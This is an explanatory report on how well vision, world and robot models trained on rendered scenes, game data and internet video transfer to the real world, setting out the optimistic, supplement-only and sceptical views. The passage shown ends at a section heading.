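# How well vision and world models trained on rendered data and internet video generalise to the real world

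## Rendered data, internet video and what it means to generalise

Rendered data is images and video that a computer program draws from a description of a scene. Internet video is footage that people recorded with ordinary cameras and put online. Developers use both to train vision models, which name or measure what a picture shows, and video generators, which produce new footage. They also use both to train robot policies, which turn a robot's observations into movements, mainly because recordings of real robots with every movement logged are scarce and slow to make. Some researchers expect that enough of this material will produce models that predict and act correctly in the real world. Others value it only as a supplement to real experience, and a third group holds that it lacks something that more of the same data cannot supply.

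### What an engine computes and what a camera records

A graphics engine calculates the colour of every pixel from a list of the shapes in a scene, their materials, the lights and the position of a virtual camera. Because the engine placed each object, it can also output exact labels showing which object a pixel belongs to, how far away that object is and which way its surface faces.

A physics engine tracks the positions, speeds, masses and friction of a set of bodies. At each tiny time step, it works out which bodies touch and what forces result, then moves the bodies accordingly. Video games and robot simulators run a physics engine and a graphics engine in a loop, with the first moving the objects and the second drawing them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulator can run thousands of robots at once on modern graphics chips.

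A simulator can also be used for its graphics without its physics. In *Real2Render2Real*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) scanned household objects with a smartphone, filmed a person handling them once, and used a robot simulator to render a thousand variations of the scene per task. They switched off collision modelling, so the software placed the objects and the robot arm where they ought to be in each frame. Over five tasks, policies trained on these renderings succeeded in about 73% of attempts on a real robot, against 67% for policies trained on 150 real demonstrations. Each rendering was much less useful than a real demonstration, since policies trained on only 150 renderings succeeded about 27% of the time. This did not matter much, because one graphics chip produced renderings 27 times as fast as a person steering a robot could produce demonstrations. The method covers only rigid or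 hinged objects that a gripper can hold, for which leaving out the physics does least harm.

A camera records only the light that reaches its sensor, not a description of the scene. A clip of somebody opening a jar shows the hands and the lid, but not how hard the fingers squeezed. *DexWild* (2025), a paper on teaching robot hands from human recordings, says internet video has vast visual diversity but lacks precise motor commands. Egocentric video, shot with a camera worn by the person acting, partly addresses this because it often comes with tracked hand positions.

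### The first rendered training sets

Rendered street scenes became a serious source of training data in 2016. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues labelled about 25,000 frames from Grand Theft Auto V. Without access to the source code, they intercepted the commands the game sent to the graphics hardware and used them to work out which patches of an image shared a shape and a texture. An annotator labelled a patch once, as road, car or pedestrian for example, and the software applied that label to matching patches in other frames. The labelling took 49 hours, but they estimated that the usual tracing by hand would have taken at least twelve person-years. In the same year, Ros and colleagues built SYNTHIA, a virtual city, and Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt real driving videos in a game engine for *Virtual KITTI*. The rebuilt videos let them change the weather or the camera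 angle while keeping the rest of the scene the same, which isn't possible on a real street.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on crude simulated images, randomly changing the textures, lights and camera positions from one image to the next. They reasoned that if the simulated scenes vary enough, a real scene will look like one more variation. The detector located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot used it to grasp them. Roboticists have used domain randomisation in some form ever since.

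### How scarce robot data is

To learn from examples, a policy needs camera images paired with motor commands. The standard way to collect these pairs is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. In *COBALT*, Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) put the largest robot datasets at around a million recorded attempts, compared with billions of images and trillions of pieces of text for other models. In their own collection effort, more than fifty novices in nine countries steered simulated robots through smartphones for five days and produced a little over fifty hours of usable demonstrations.

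The best-known measure of the shortage comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset then reported amounted to about one year. He credits the conversion to a post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Language models read text in tokens, which are fragments somewhat shorter than a word. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words per minute, which gives 23,400 tokens an hour, or about 205 million in a year of reading without sleep. At that rate, a training set of 20 trillion tokens would take roughly 97,500 years to read.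 That size is reasonable, given that the Dwarkesh Podcast puts current training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The 10,000 hours of robot data that Physical Intelligence collected for its first model, π0, come to 1.1 years.

Goldberg's estimate became famous for its conclusion that, at present rates of collection, a robot dataset on the scale of ChatGPT's is 100,000 years away. The ratio is sound as a rough figure, but the forecast assumes a constant rate of collection, and the rate has risen. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of the shared dataset Open X-Embodiment, recalled in IBM Think's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that around 2023 the largest research datasets held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment brought that to about 2,000. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text, gives 20,000 hours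 for the recent LingBot-VLA. That is hundreds of times as much as the largest datasets held about three years earlier, but it is still only a little over two years of continuous experience.

The measure used for the gap is also open to question. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted in Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, prefers to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, which he estimates are 10 to 100 times larger. But Wing VC also points out that thirty frames of a gripper moving slowly towards a cup contain less information than thirty tokens of prose. Hours are also a poor measure of variety. Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics, the package-sorting company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from working robots, over twenty times the "largest" dataset in his own estimate, but all of it comes from handling parcels.

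A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, estimates how long it would take to collect two trillion tokens of robot data. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens a second, which means about 6,300 years of continuous running, or 70,000 after allowing for idle time and rounding up. A fleet of 1,000 robots cuts this to 70 years. The post then divides by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, which leaves 0.7 years. These two divisions assume that simulation and human video can each stand in for robot experience and that their benefits multiply. The post notes that this may be false if the hard part of robotics is the contact between gripper and object.

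### World models, video generators and policies

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, ideally given an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it by a probability, which in simplified notation is

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

and reads: given the present state $s$ and the action $a$, how probable is each next state $s'$, each next observation $o'$, and each reward $r$ (a score for how well the task is going). The subscript $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. For a cup on a table and a push of a certain strength from the left, the world model predicts where the cup will come to rest.

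A policy takes in the cup and the table and outputs an action, such as a push. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that a policy learned for one task usually has to be learned again when the task changes, whereas knowledge of how cups slide applies to any goal that involves cups. A robot with a world model can also simulate ten pushes and carry out only the best.

A video generator predicts future frames as pixels, so it can produce a plausible continuation of a clip from its first second. Many generators don't take actions as input. OpenAI's Sora started a debate over whether such a system is a world model. It only partly meets the definition above, because it can continue a video of the cup but can't predict the effect of a push that the user chooses. Generators that do take actions meet the definition, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which produces environments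 a user can move around in. A latent predictive model, of which Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the leading example, predicts an internal summary of the future frames instead of their pixels. The summary can keep the cup's position and leave out the exact glint on the glaze, but nobody can check the prediction by looking at it.

Oh also describes implicit world models, which are large networks that have learned regularities of the world but have no separate part that predicts the next state. Explicit world models are easier to test, because a researcher can give one an action and compare the state it predicts with what happens.

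Actions matter for a further reason, which Oh takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observing that one event tends to follow another is different from knowing what will follow if one intervenes to cause the first. Suppose that glass ornaments in home videos nearly always reach the table unbroken because people set them down with care. A model that has learned only what usually follows may predict that an ornament will survive the trip from hand to table, but a robot about to let go of one needs to predict what will happen if it does.

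### Four parts of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues measure the distance between a simulator and reality with two averages:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

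$T$ gives the next state after an action, $O$ gives what the sensors register in a state, and $D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both averages are taken over situations that occur in reality. A simulator can therefore be quite wrong about events that never happen without increasing either average, whereas a small error in the friction between fingertip and cup counts in every grasp.

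The appearance gap is the difference between how rendered and real scenes look to a camera. For example, a polished kitchen floor reflects the window and the chair legs, but a rendered version may be a plain grey surface.

The dynamics gap is the difference between how things move, touch and deform in simulation and in the real world. A full paper cup deforms when a hand grips it, but most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and reduce the area of contact to a few points. Goldberg illustrates how precise manipulation must be with a glass of water, which a hand can drop because of an error of less than a millimetre.

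A robot's sensors and actuators (its motors and their electronics) add errors between its program and the world. For example, as a robot's battery drains, the same command can produce less movement, just as the same squeeze of a cordless drill's trigger turns the screw less when the battery is low. Simulated motors mostly deliver the commanded force immediately, and simulators rarely include the battery.

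The last part is content, meaning which events the material contains. People film birthday cakes, but hardly anyone films someone feeling along the wall for a light switch. Aljalbout and colleagues use a different fourth heading, system design, which covers things like network delays and safety stops. Content needs a heading when the training material is footage that somebody else chose to shoot.

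No simulator will match reality completely, but Aljalbout and colleagues argue that none has to, because a policy can be robust to the differences that remain. They define a separate performance gap, the difference between a policy's average score in simulation and in reality. A policy that fails in both places has a performance gap of zero, so the gap has to be read alongside the policy's success on the real machine.

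### In distribution, new combinations, out of distribution

A model of physical reality generalises if it predicts correctly for objects, conditions and actions that were not in its training data. How hard this is depends on how the new case differs from the training data.

Suppose a model is trained on steel balls dropped from heights between one and two metres. A drop from 1.5 metres is in distribution because it lies within that range, even if the exact height is new. Almost any method can handle it. The true fall times from one and two metres are 0.45 and 0.64 seconds, and a straight line between those two points gives 0.545 seconds for 1.5 metres, close to the correct 0.553. A drop from 20 metres is far out of distribution. The same line gives 4.0 seconds, but the ball lands after 2.0, an error that the test at 1.5 metres would not have revealed.

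A model that had learned that fall time grows with the square root of height would correctly predict how long the steel ball takes to fall 20 metres. It would be wrong about a table-tennis ball, which takes nearly three seconds because air resistance limits its speed to about nine metres a second. The law was correct for the balls in the training set because air resistance had too small an effect on them to notice. The table-tennis ball is a new object, throwing a ball instead of dropping it would be a new action, and dropping it on the Moon would be a new condition.

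New combinations of familiar values lie in between. If the training set holds small balls dropped from high up and large balls dropped from low down, a large ball dropped from high up is a new combination. Robots usually face this case. Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that an object has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and that a hand with fingers brings the total to perhaps twenty. With ten settings for each, six degrees of freedom allow a million combinations and twenty allow a hundred billion billion. No dataset, rendered or recorded, will cover more than a tiny fraction of those, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen will keep meeting familiar things in arrangements that were not in its training data.

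## The view that rendered worlds and video can be enough

Optimists argue that varied training data solves this problem. In their view, a model trained on enough different scenes has to learn what the scenes have in common, including how the physical world behaves.

OpenAI popularised this idea in 2024 when it presented Sora. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*, the company called the scaling of video generators "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It also acknowledged that Sora got breaking glass wrong, that food did not always change when somebody ate it, and that objects appeared out of nowhere. OpenAI expected further scaling to fix these faults. Its claim was only about prediction, whereas most people who defend the position today want to build robots.

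### The argument for it

Much of the recent case for this view comes from Jang, a robotics researcher at NVIDIA writing in a personal capacity. Jang's *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026) argues that the great advances in AI came from data that people had already produced in ordinary life. GPT-3 learned from their writing and image generators from their pictures. Teleoperation can't provide such a supply, because ten robots record at most ten hours of work in an hour, and they record only what a laboratory chose to stage. People, by contrast, are "robots that have already been deployed at scale", eight billion of them, each awake for about sixteen hours a day.

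Jang expects developers to train a model on 100 million hours of egocentric video within a few years. That is 5,000 times the 20,000 hours of robot data used to train LingBot-VLA, but only 45 seconds from each living person. Nobody has collected that much yet. Jang thinks people might record it with smart glasses as they go about their day, but he concedes that too few people wear them. A more elaborate rig would again require paid demonstrators, whom he wants to avoid.

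Liu and Shorinwa (2026) argue in *CLAP* that footage from different sources can be used together because the physics is the same whoever acts, so a bottle tips and a drawer slides the same way whether a human hand or a robot gripper moves it. They therefore think it a mistake to train a world model on a single type of robot, as most earlier work did. Their premise is true, but it doesn't show that footage is enough. A full bottle and an empty one obey the same laws and can look identical until somebody lifts them. Footage from many sources may still leave out the masses and forces that a robot has to get right.

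Rendered worlds can provide some of the information that cameras don't capture, including a record of the person's actions. The New York company General Intuition has built its business on this. Its sister company, Medal, runs a platform where players post clips of their games. According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), the clips come with a record of which button the player pressed and when, so they combine the scale of internet video with the action labels that such video lacks.

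Games are also full of events that are rare on real roads. Takahashi (2026), in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models*, quotes a post by the company's chief executive, Pim de Witte, saying that on any given day it sees "more accidents in sim than across the entire USA". This is an advantage for a driving model, since ordinary road footage contains few crashes. But game developers choose how cars slide and crumple, often to make the game more fun. The seconds before a crash, when a driver can still brake, probably carry over to real roads better than the crash does.

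In *Introducing GWM-1* (2025), the video company Runway makes a related argument for worlds that a model generates. It says real progress requires models that learn from their mistakes, and that they can make those mistakes much faster in simulation. GWM-1 generates video frame by frame in response to commands, so a developer can simulate what would have happened if a robot had moved differently.

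Games and generated video are not faithful copies of reality, but defenders of the optimistic view reply that breadth mattered more than fidelity in language and image recognition. Language models trained on the web, which is full of errors, overtook systems that specialists had built for single tasks. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. It matched a standard network on the ImageNet recognition test without using any of that test's labelled training pictures. The object detector that Tobin and colleagues trained on crude but varied simulated images is a small example of the same effect.

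De Witte thinks robotics is where language was before GPT-3, according to Silicon Canals, which relays a TechCrunch report of June 2026. He expects one broad base model to replace many narrow ones. In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* (2026), he dismisses the objection that players mostly upload their victories. He says the company has other data too, and that it is better to start with a very large dataset than a small one.

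People who hold this view also see no limit yet to the gains from more data. Jang writes that robotics has barely begun to use the available human experience, and some experiments have found that robots improve when trained on more hours of video of people. These results are a good reason to collect more data, but they don't show how much further robots will improve.

### How much robot data the programmes still use

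Few of these researchers believe that a robot needs no real interaction data. That position is easiest to defend for walking, where some policies have gone straight from simulation to real robots. Among the companies that build on video, the robot maker 1X comes closest to it. 1X says that the world model in its humanoid, NEO, can handle unfamiliar objects and tasks without pretraining on large robot datasets or on teleoperated demonstrations of anything similar. The model generates a video of the task and derives NEO's movements from it. This claim doesn't rule out the use of a smaller robot dataset, and something still has to translate the video into commands for NEO's motors. 1X also gives some of the credit to the hardware, which it designed so that human movements would transfer well.

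General Intuition reports using the least robot data. According to ZURB's *Robots got a base model and a ticker symbol*, the company trained a model on millions of hours of game data, then fine-tuned it on eight minutes of real data from a four-legged robot. Using only a front camera, the robot coped with a room of unfamiliar objects and people walking about. Eight minutes is very little data, but the task suits the training material. Four-legged robots usually come with a controller that handles balance and foot placement. If this one did, the model only had to choose where to go, much as a player does with a joystick. The company also has sources of data other than game clips. GamesBeat's interview describes its Nerve platform, which pays people to play games and to control robots remotely, in simulation and in the real world.

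DreamZero, a world-action model from Jang's group, outputs future frames and the robot's movements together. Jang says it adapted to a new robot after thirty minutes of "play data", which is a recording of a robot moving about and handling things without a set task. But the model had already learned from recordings of another robot. Jang expects that even a model trained on 100 million hours of human video would need a few hours of play data to work on a humanoid.

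According to *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Runway trained a separate version of GWM-1 for robotics on unspecified robot data. In September 2026, Runway released Praxis-1, a world-action model that anyone can download. Runway says that large-scale video gives Praxis-1 "a head start on a new embodiment", meaning a new robot body, before any fine-tuning. This is a much weaker claim than saying that video is enough, and developers still have to fine-tune the model for each new robot.

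CLAP's design shows why training ends with robot data. Because most internet video has no action labels, Liu and Shorinwa first train a network to compress the change between two frames into 32 numbers. A second network learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and these numbers. The numbers then serve as stand-in actions, and a video model learns to predict what follows from them. They aren't commands a robot can follow, so the researchers replace the model's action input with one that takes seven numbers, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. They then continue training on robot recordings that include those values.

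The resulting models match or come close to the best models built for a single robot, and planning with them improved existing policies on real tasks. However, one weakness of the stand-in actions is that their 32 numbers can encode what happened as well as what the actor did to cause it, because the compressing network sees both frames. If a cup falls between the two frames, the numbers may encode the fall itself.

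Other training methods use far more robot data. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, starts from a general video generator and trains it on over 10,000 hours of robot video before adding the part that outputs movements. That is about as many hours as Physical Intelligence collected for π0. Starting from a video model changes how developers use robot footage, but they still have to collect it. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company trained its Cosmos 3 model on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples from robot manipulation, driving and egocentric motion. The action samples are about 0.7% of the items. NVIDIA then trains the model further to produce a policy for a particular robot arm.

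### Where the comparison with language breaks down

A language model is trained on text and produces text, so learning to predict the next word is already learning to act. In a roboticist's terms, text includes its own action labels. Ordinary video does not include the motor commands a robot has to produce.

The comparison therefore holds better for some uses than for others. Vision models take images as input and video generators also produce them, so footage is a sample of the domain where both will work. CLIP's success is good evidence that broad training data helps a robot recognise a mug, but much weaker evidence that it will teach the robot to pick the mug up.

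Developers no longer train language models on text alone either. They also use trial and error, for example by having the models write programs and checking whether the programs run. These are real programs, so the practice takes place in the real domain. Robots can't practise in the real world as easily. Runway's learned simulator is meant to give them another way to practise, but it would have to predict correctly what follows from a robot's mistakes, including mistakes nobody has filmed.

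Game recordings avoid part of the objection because they include actions, as text does, and pair each picture with one. De Witte told GamesBeat that his company predicts actions, not pixels. He also argued that a player's mouse movements simulate eye movements, which even a camera on the forehead would miss. But these are actions in a game, and only some carry over well to robots. "Push the stick left" easily becomes a command for a robot on legs or wheels. Picking something up, however, often takes a single button press, after which the object appears in the character's hand, so a robot with twenty finger joints can learn very little about grasping from it.

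### Learning to predict first and to act later

Supporters answer that a robot can learn to see and predict from video, then learn to control its own body from a small amount of robot data. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines a world-action model as a policy that adapts a pretrained video or world model to output actions as well.

Suppose a robot has to untie a shoelace. The video model generates frames in which the gripper takes one end of the lace and pulls. An inverse dynamics model, or an equivalent part of the same network, then predicts the motor commands that would move the arm from each frame to the next. It has to be trained on recordings of that arm moving, but they don't have to show shoelaces. The amount of robot data needed then grows with the number of different robot bodies instead of the number of tasks, which is why thirty minutes of recordings might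 be enough.

DreamZero offers some evidence for this view. Jang reports that it attempted to untie shoelaces, iron and shake hands, although no robot in its training data had made those motions. He credits the web video used to train the model, most of which shows people. In another experiment, adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of a different robot or of people, without action labels, produced a relative improvement of more than 42%. Both this gain and the model's quick adaptation to a new robot depended on similar camera viewpoints. Jang describes the model as being in an "AI Slop" phase, in which the robot approaches from the right direction and makes contact in plausible places but doesn't finish the job accurately or reliably.

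Jang also argues that a model which correctly predicts a hand grasping and a cup tilting must have learned the dynamics, and that people can check this by watching the video. That is too strong, because a video can look right without showing how hard the hand has to squeeze. To make the model steerable, he wants to add dense captions to the human footage, such as "grasping the handle", so that the model learns how the world changes when a person intends something. This plan has a similar limit, because the caption would be the same for a gentle grip and a crushing one.

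Prediction also cannot always be separated from action. Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card that is lying flat on a table. A person slides a fingertip under the card's edge and pinches, but a robot with a simple two-finger gripper has to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. A model trained on video of a million people picking up cards by hand would predict the wrong plan for the gripper, and no inverse dynamics model could correct it, because the mistake is already in the predicted video.

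This is the main reason Jang favours humanoids, whose bodies resemble those in the footage. But a humanlike hand has many more joints, and he expects the robot data needed for inverse dynamics to grow with their number, though he doesn't know by how much. So the robots that benefit most from human video may also need the most robot data. Jang also hopes a small amount of touch and force data will be enough once a model has learned from video, as a small amount of action data was for DreamZero, but he says nobody has demonstrated this yet.

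## The view that they supplement real experience but cannot replace it

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is happy to train robots on simulation and video, but objects to using them as a substitute for real robot data. His essay *Sporks of AGI*, named after the half-spoon, half-fork that does neither job well, discusses three such substitutes: simulation, video of people, and hand-held grippers. A hand-held gripper is a robot-style claw with a camera on it that a person carries and squeezes.

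### When a substitute works

According to Levine, a substitute helps only with behaviours that work both in the substitute and on the real robot, and only where the model cannot tell the two settings apart.

Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a paper cup of coffee in a simulator that treats the cup as rigid. A grip that would crush a real cup works in the simulator. Tightening the fingers until the cup starts to give is a good technique with a real cup, but the robot can't practise it on a simulated cup that never gives. It can usefully learn a moderate grip near the stiff base, which works on both cups. But it will use that grip on a real cup only if the real images resemble the simulated ones closely enough to produce the same response.

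People have to find this overlap by hand. They choose which tasks to simulate, which textures to vary and how a person's fingers should correspond to a gripper. Levine expects these choices to become a bottleneck as models improve.

### Why a stronger model might learn less from a substitute

During training, a policy adjusts itself to output, for each image $o$, the action $a$ recorded with it. If simulated and real images look alike to the model, it has to learn a single rule, $\pi(a \mid o)$, for both. The simulated examples then also change what it does in the real world. But if it can detect where each image came from, it can learn two rules instead,

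$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{simulated}) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid o, \text{real}),$$

and nothing in the training makes them agree. A small network may miss the difference between an engine's clean shadows and a camera's grain. A large one will probably pick it up, because large networks are good at finding faint regularities. As models grow, they can tell the two sources apart in more and more cases, and the overlap shrinks.

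In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Patel asked Levine why robots don't learn as much from simulators as airline pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot knows the simulator is practice for flying real passengers, whereas a model is just trained to do well on several datasets. He compared the model to someone who has become good at a flying game and then has to fly an aeroplane.

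However, a model that can tell two kinds of data apart may still learn from both. Language models can distinguish French from English, but they use much of the same knowledge in both. One reader of Levine's essay raised this point and suspected that robot data lacks diversity because developers usually have only a handful of set-ups.

Levine's own evidence points the same way. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he describes an experiment from the year before he and his colleagues founded Physical Intelligence. They asked 33 other laboratories for recordings of their robots, trained one model on all the recordings and sent it to a few of the laboratories for testing. On average, its success rate was 50% higher than that of the system each laboratory had built for its own robot. Physical Intelligence's current model also learns from many robots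 and works out from the camera image which one it is controlling. It can therefore tell its sources apart, and this does no obvious harm.

However, these models' training data included real recordings of the robots they went on to control. A developer with no real data has more reason to worry about the shrinking overlap than one who has some. Levine's interviews fit this narrower reading. He told Patel that large models trained on real data get much better at using other data, just as language models can use synthetic text because they first learned from a lot of human writing.

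The shrinking overlap is also predicted rather than measured. Another reader doubted that anyone could show performance falling in this way, and suggested that simulators might improve as fast as models get better at telling simulated data from real data. Co-training experiments, which put real and simulated recordings in one training set, test part of the argument.

### What hiding the difference costs

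If a model can tell simulated images from real ones, a developer can try to remove the clues. Domain randomisation does this for textures and lighting. In video of people, a developer can edit out the hands or paint a robot arm over them.

Levine objects that this weakens the model. Large models are useful because they pick up subtle patterns that nobody specified, and a model that has learned to ignore a clue will ignore it on the real robot too. For example, the shine on a wet plate shows that it is slippery. If the simulator varies shininess at random, the model learns to ignore shine and will grip a wet plate like a dry one.

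Hand-held grippers have a similar problem. A camera on the gripper records mostly the gripper and the object, so the footage looks much the same whether a person or a robot is holding the gripper. But a robot that relies on this view alone can't detect when its elbow is about to hit a shelf.

Ignoring colour did little harm to the detector that Tobin and colleagues trained on randomly coloured objects, because colour doesn't affect where an object is. It should do more harm in tasks that depend on judging materials by their appearance.

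### Learning on the job

Levine also argues that a simulator can't supply new information. It contains the physics that programmers wrote into it or, if it is a learned model, what it learned from recordings. A robot can use it to rehearse and compare possible actions, but Levine told Patel that this "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world".

Simulated practice is still very useful when the rules are known. Chess programs have become stronger than any human by playing against themselves, because the rules of chess are all they need. Walking is fairly similar, since a simulator mainly needs the robot's weights and joints and a rough model of the ground. Handling an unfamiliar plastic bag is much harder to simulate, because nobody has measured how that bag slides and crumples.

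Levine's alternative is to put robots to work and train on the results. A robot does a useful job, and when it fails, it recovers or a person helps it. Developers use the record to improve the model, which can then take on more jobs. He calls this a flywheel. According to Heater, Physical Intelligence has tried it with a robot that assembles boxes for a chocolate factory and another that makes coffee in the company's office, though Levine describes both as experiments.

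People can help by taking control of the robot to demonstrate the right movement, or by telling it what to do. While developing the model π0.5, Levine's team found that once the robot had basic skills, spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink" were enough to improve it further. Avoiding some of the remaining mistakes takes common sense more than dexterity. In one test, a robot washing dishes dropped a clean plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again.

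Levine thinks many researchers have wrongly assumed that real data is out of reach. He compares collecting it to building a house or a bridge, which takes money and labour but no new invention. With a million robots at work, the problem would be deciding which recordings to throw away. A fleet that size is still some way off. According to the abstract of Levine's 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, most robot learning systems still rely mainly on demonstrations.

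### How much real data is enough

A common objection is that Levine's claim is close to a truism. One reader wrote that the best training data obviously comes from the real task, and that the question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player can become quite strong through drills before facing real opponents, so most of the learning happens on a substitute. Levine replied that quite a few readers had found the essay obvious, with about half thinking it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong.

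The objection is fair against the claim that an hour of real data is better than an hour of any substitute. It doesn't apply to the claim that substitutes lose value as models grow, because that claim could easily be false. Levine told Patel that nobody knows how much real data is needed. He prefers to ask how much it takes to make a robot useful enough that it can start collecting data through its work and improving from it.

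Some recent results suggest that a robot can learn a single task from very little real data. *SimScale* (2026) starts from one human demonstration and generates simulated variations of it. Policies trained only on this simulated data made more than 5,000 attempts on real robots. Success rose to more than 96% on each of three tasks as the number of simulated objects grew from 10 to 160 and the number of recorded movements per task grew from 1,000 to 16,000. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Levine's view, although a general-purpose robot would need to do far more than three tasks.

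Another system, *ARSTAG* (2026), turns one photograph and a written instruction into simulated demonstrations. With this data, π0.5 succeeded in 74.6% of attempts on average over seven real tasks. But π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model, had already learned from real robots, so the result also fits Levine's advice to add simulation to a model that has a lot of real experience.

A reader objected that a human hand is more like a many-fingered robot hand than a two-fingered gripper is. If future robots have many-fingered hands, the reader argued, gripper recordings are a worse substitute than video of people, even though they come from real robots. This is a good point about hand shape, but gripper recordings include the motor commands, which video of people lacks. The objection also matters less to Levine, who doesn't expect most robots to look like people.

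### What deployment data is worth

The roboticist Chris Paxton doubts that deployed robots will produce very useful data. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* (2026), he argues that most useful jobs require a success rate between 97% and 99.9%. The easiest way to reach that rate is to narrow the job, for example by always presenting the same part in the same place. The robot then sees almost nothing new, and its data doesn't help with the next job.

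A robot learns the most from its failures, but these also become rarer as it improves. Paxton gives the example of a Xiaomi robot that fits self-tapping nuts. Its success rate took about four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%. At 90.2%, a robot needs about 1,000 attempts to produce 100 failures. At 98% it needs 5,000, and at 99.9% it needs 100,000.

Opinion on this is divided at Levine's own company, Physical Intelligence. Paxton cites a post by Kyle Vedder, who works there, that makes similar points. According to *Moneyball for Physical AI*, Vedder argues that the customers willing to pay for early robots tend to need them for jobs with little variety, while Evan Beard of the robot maker Standard Bots argues for deploying first.

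Levine accepts part of the criticism. He told Heater that some repetitive tasks may teach a model very little after a few hours, and that the best jobs are ones a robot does decently but still sometimes gets wrong. But he disputes the claim that robots must be nearly perfect before anyone will use them. A driving mistake can kill somebody, but a robot that folds a T-shirt badly can try again, and a person working alongside it can step in. Robots can therefore start some jobs with a success rate well below 97%, if customers will put up with the failures.

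It is still unclear whether enough customers will do so. Paxton thinks homes are the best candidate because they constantly produce new situations. Companies such as Weave Robotics and 1X can have a person steer a home robot remotely when it gets stuck, though Paxton calls this an "excruciating" way to collect data. He still expects that having many more robots doing interesting things and sharing what they record will eventually solve the problem.

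### Measuring the real world and practising in a copy

World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, measures a real task, builds a simulation of it, trains a policy in the simulation and then runs the policy on the robot. It acquired the robotics company SceniX in July 2026 and published its first results a week later in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026).

For a real robot and task, the team records the surroundings, the objects, the robot's sensors and some demonstrations, then reconstructs them as a simulation. To check the simulation, they run the same sequence of movements in it and on the real robot, without corrections, and compare how the objects move. They then vary the lighting, clutter, camera position, physical properties and starting positions to produce thousands of versions of the task.

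World Labs trained policies entirely in these simulations and ran them on real robots. In five tasks, including routing a power cord around a refrigerator and moving test tubes, the robot worked for an hour without human help. The company concludes that simulation can be a primary source of training experience and "not merely a supplement to hardware data", which contradicts Levine.

These tasks are impressive, especially those with flexible cables, which are difficult to simulate. But World Labs doesn't say how many attempts the robots made in the one-hour runs or compare its policies with ones trained on real recordings. If a robot made sixty attempts in an hour without failing, its true failure rate could still be almost 5%, which is too high for the reliability Paxton thinks most jobs need.

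World Labs also uses simulation to decide which policies are worth testing on hardware. For a task in which one robot arm passes a cube to the other, the team tested each version of a policy in 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones. Half of each set used cube positions outside the training range. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they tended to fail in similar places in both.

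The phrase "zero real-world training data" means that the policy learned from no real recordings. The simulation was still built from measurements of the real scene, so in Levine's terms, information about the world enters the system through the simulator instead of the policy's training set.

*RoboBuilder* (2026) illustrates how much such measurements can matter. In it, AI agents design small motorised machines to cross obstacle courses. The first simulator used public data about the parts and no real runs, and none of the 15 designs that succeeded in it crossed the real course. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 then corrected the simulator to match the real runs, adding joints that pull apart, gears that skip and batteries that weaken. After this, 57 of 86 simulated successes also worked in reality. The increase from none to two thirds is large, but the two counts cover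 different sets of runs, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The open question for World Labs is how much work each new task requires. The company says it can reuse one reconstruction for many policies and robots, which would spread out the work of making it. But a household robot encounters new objects every day, and somebody would have to measure them, or the robot would have to handle objects that are in none of its simulations. Levine's approach avoids the reconstruction but needs many more robots at work.

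## The view that something essential is missing from them

Levine wants robots to learn on the job, and World Labs wants them to practise in copies of real scenes. Both treat the shortage of experience as fixable with money and engineering. Other researchers think a model needs something that no amount of rendered data or internet video will supply.

### Failing today and failing at any size

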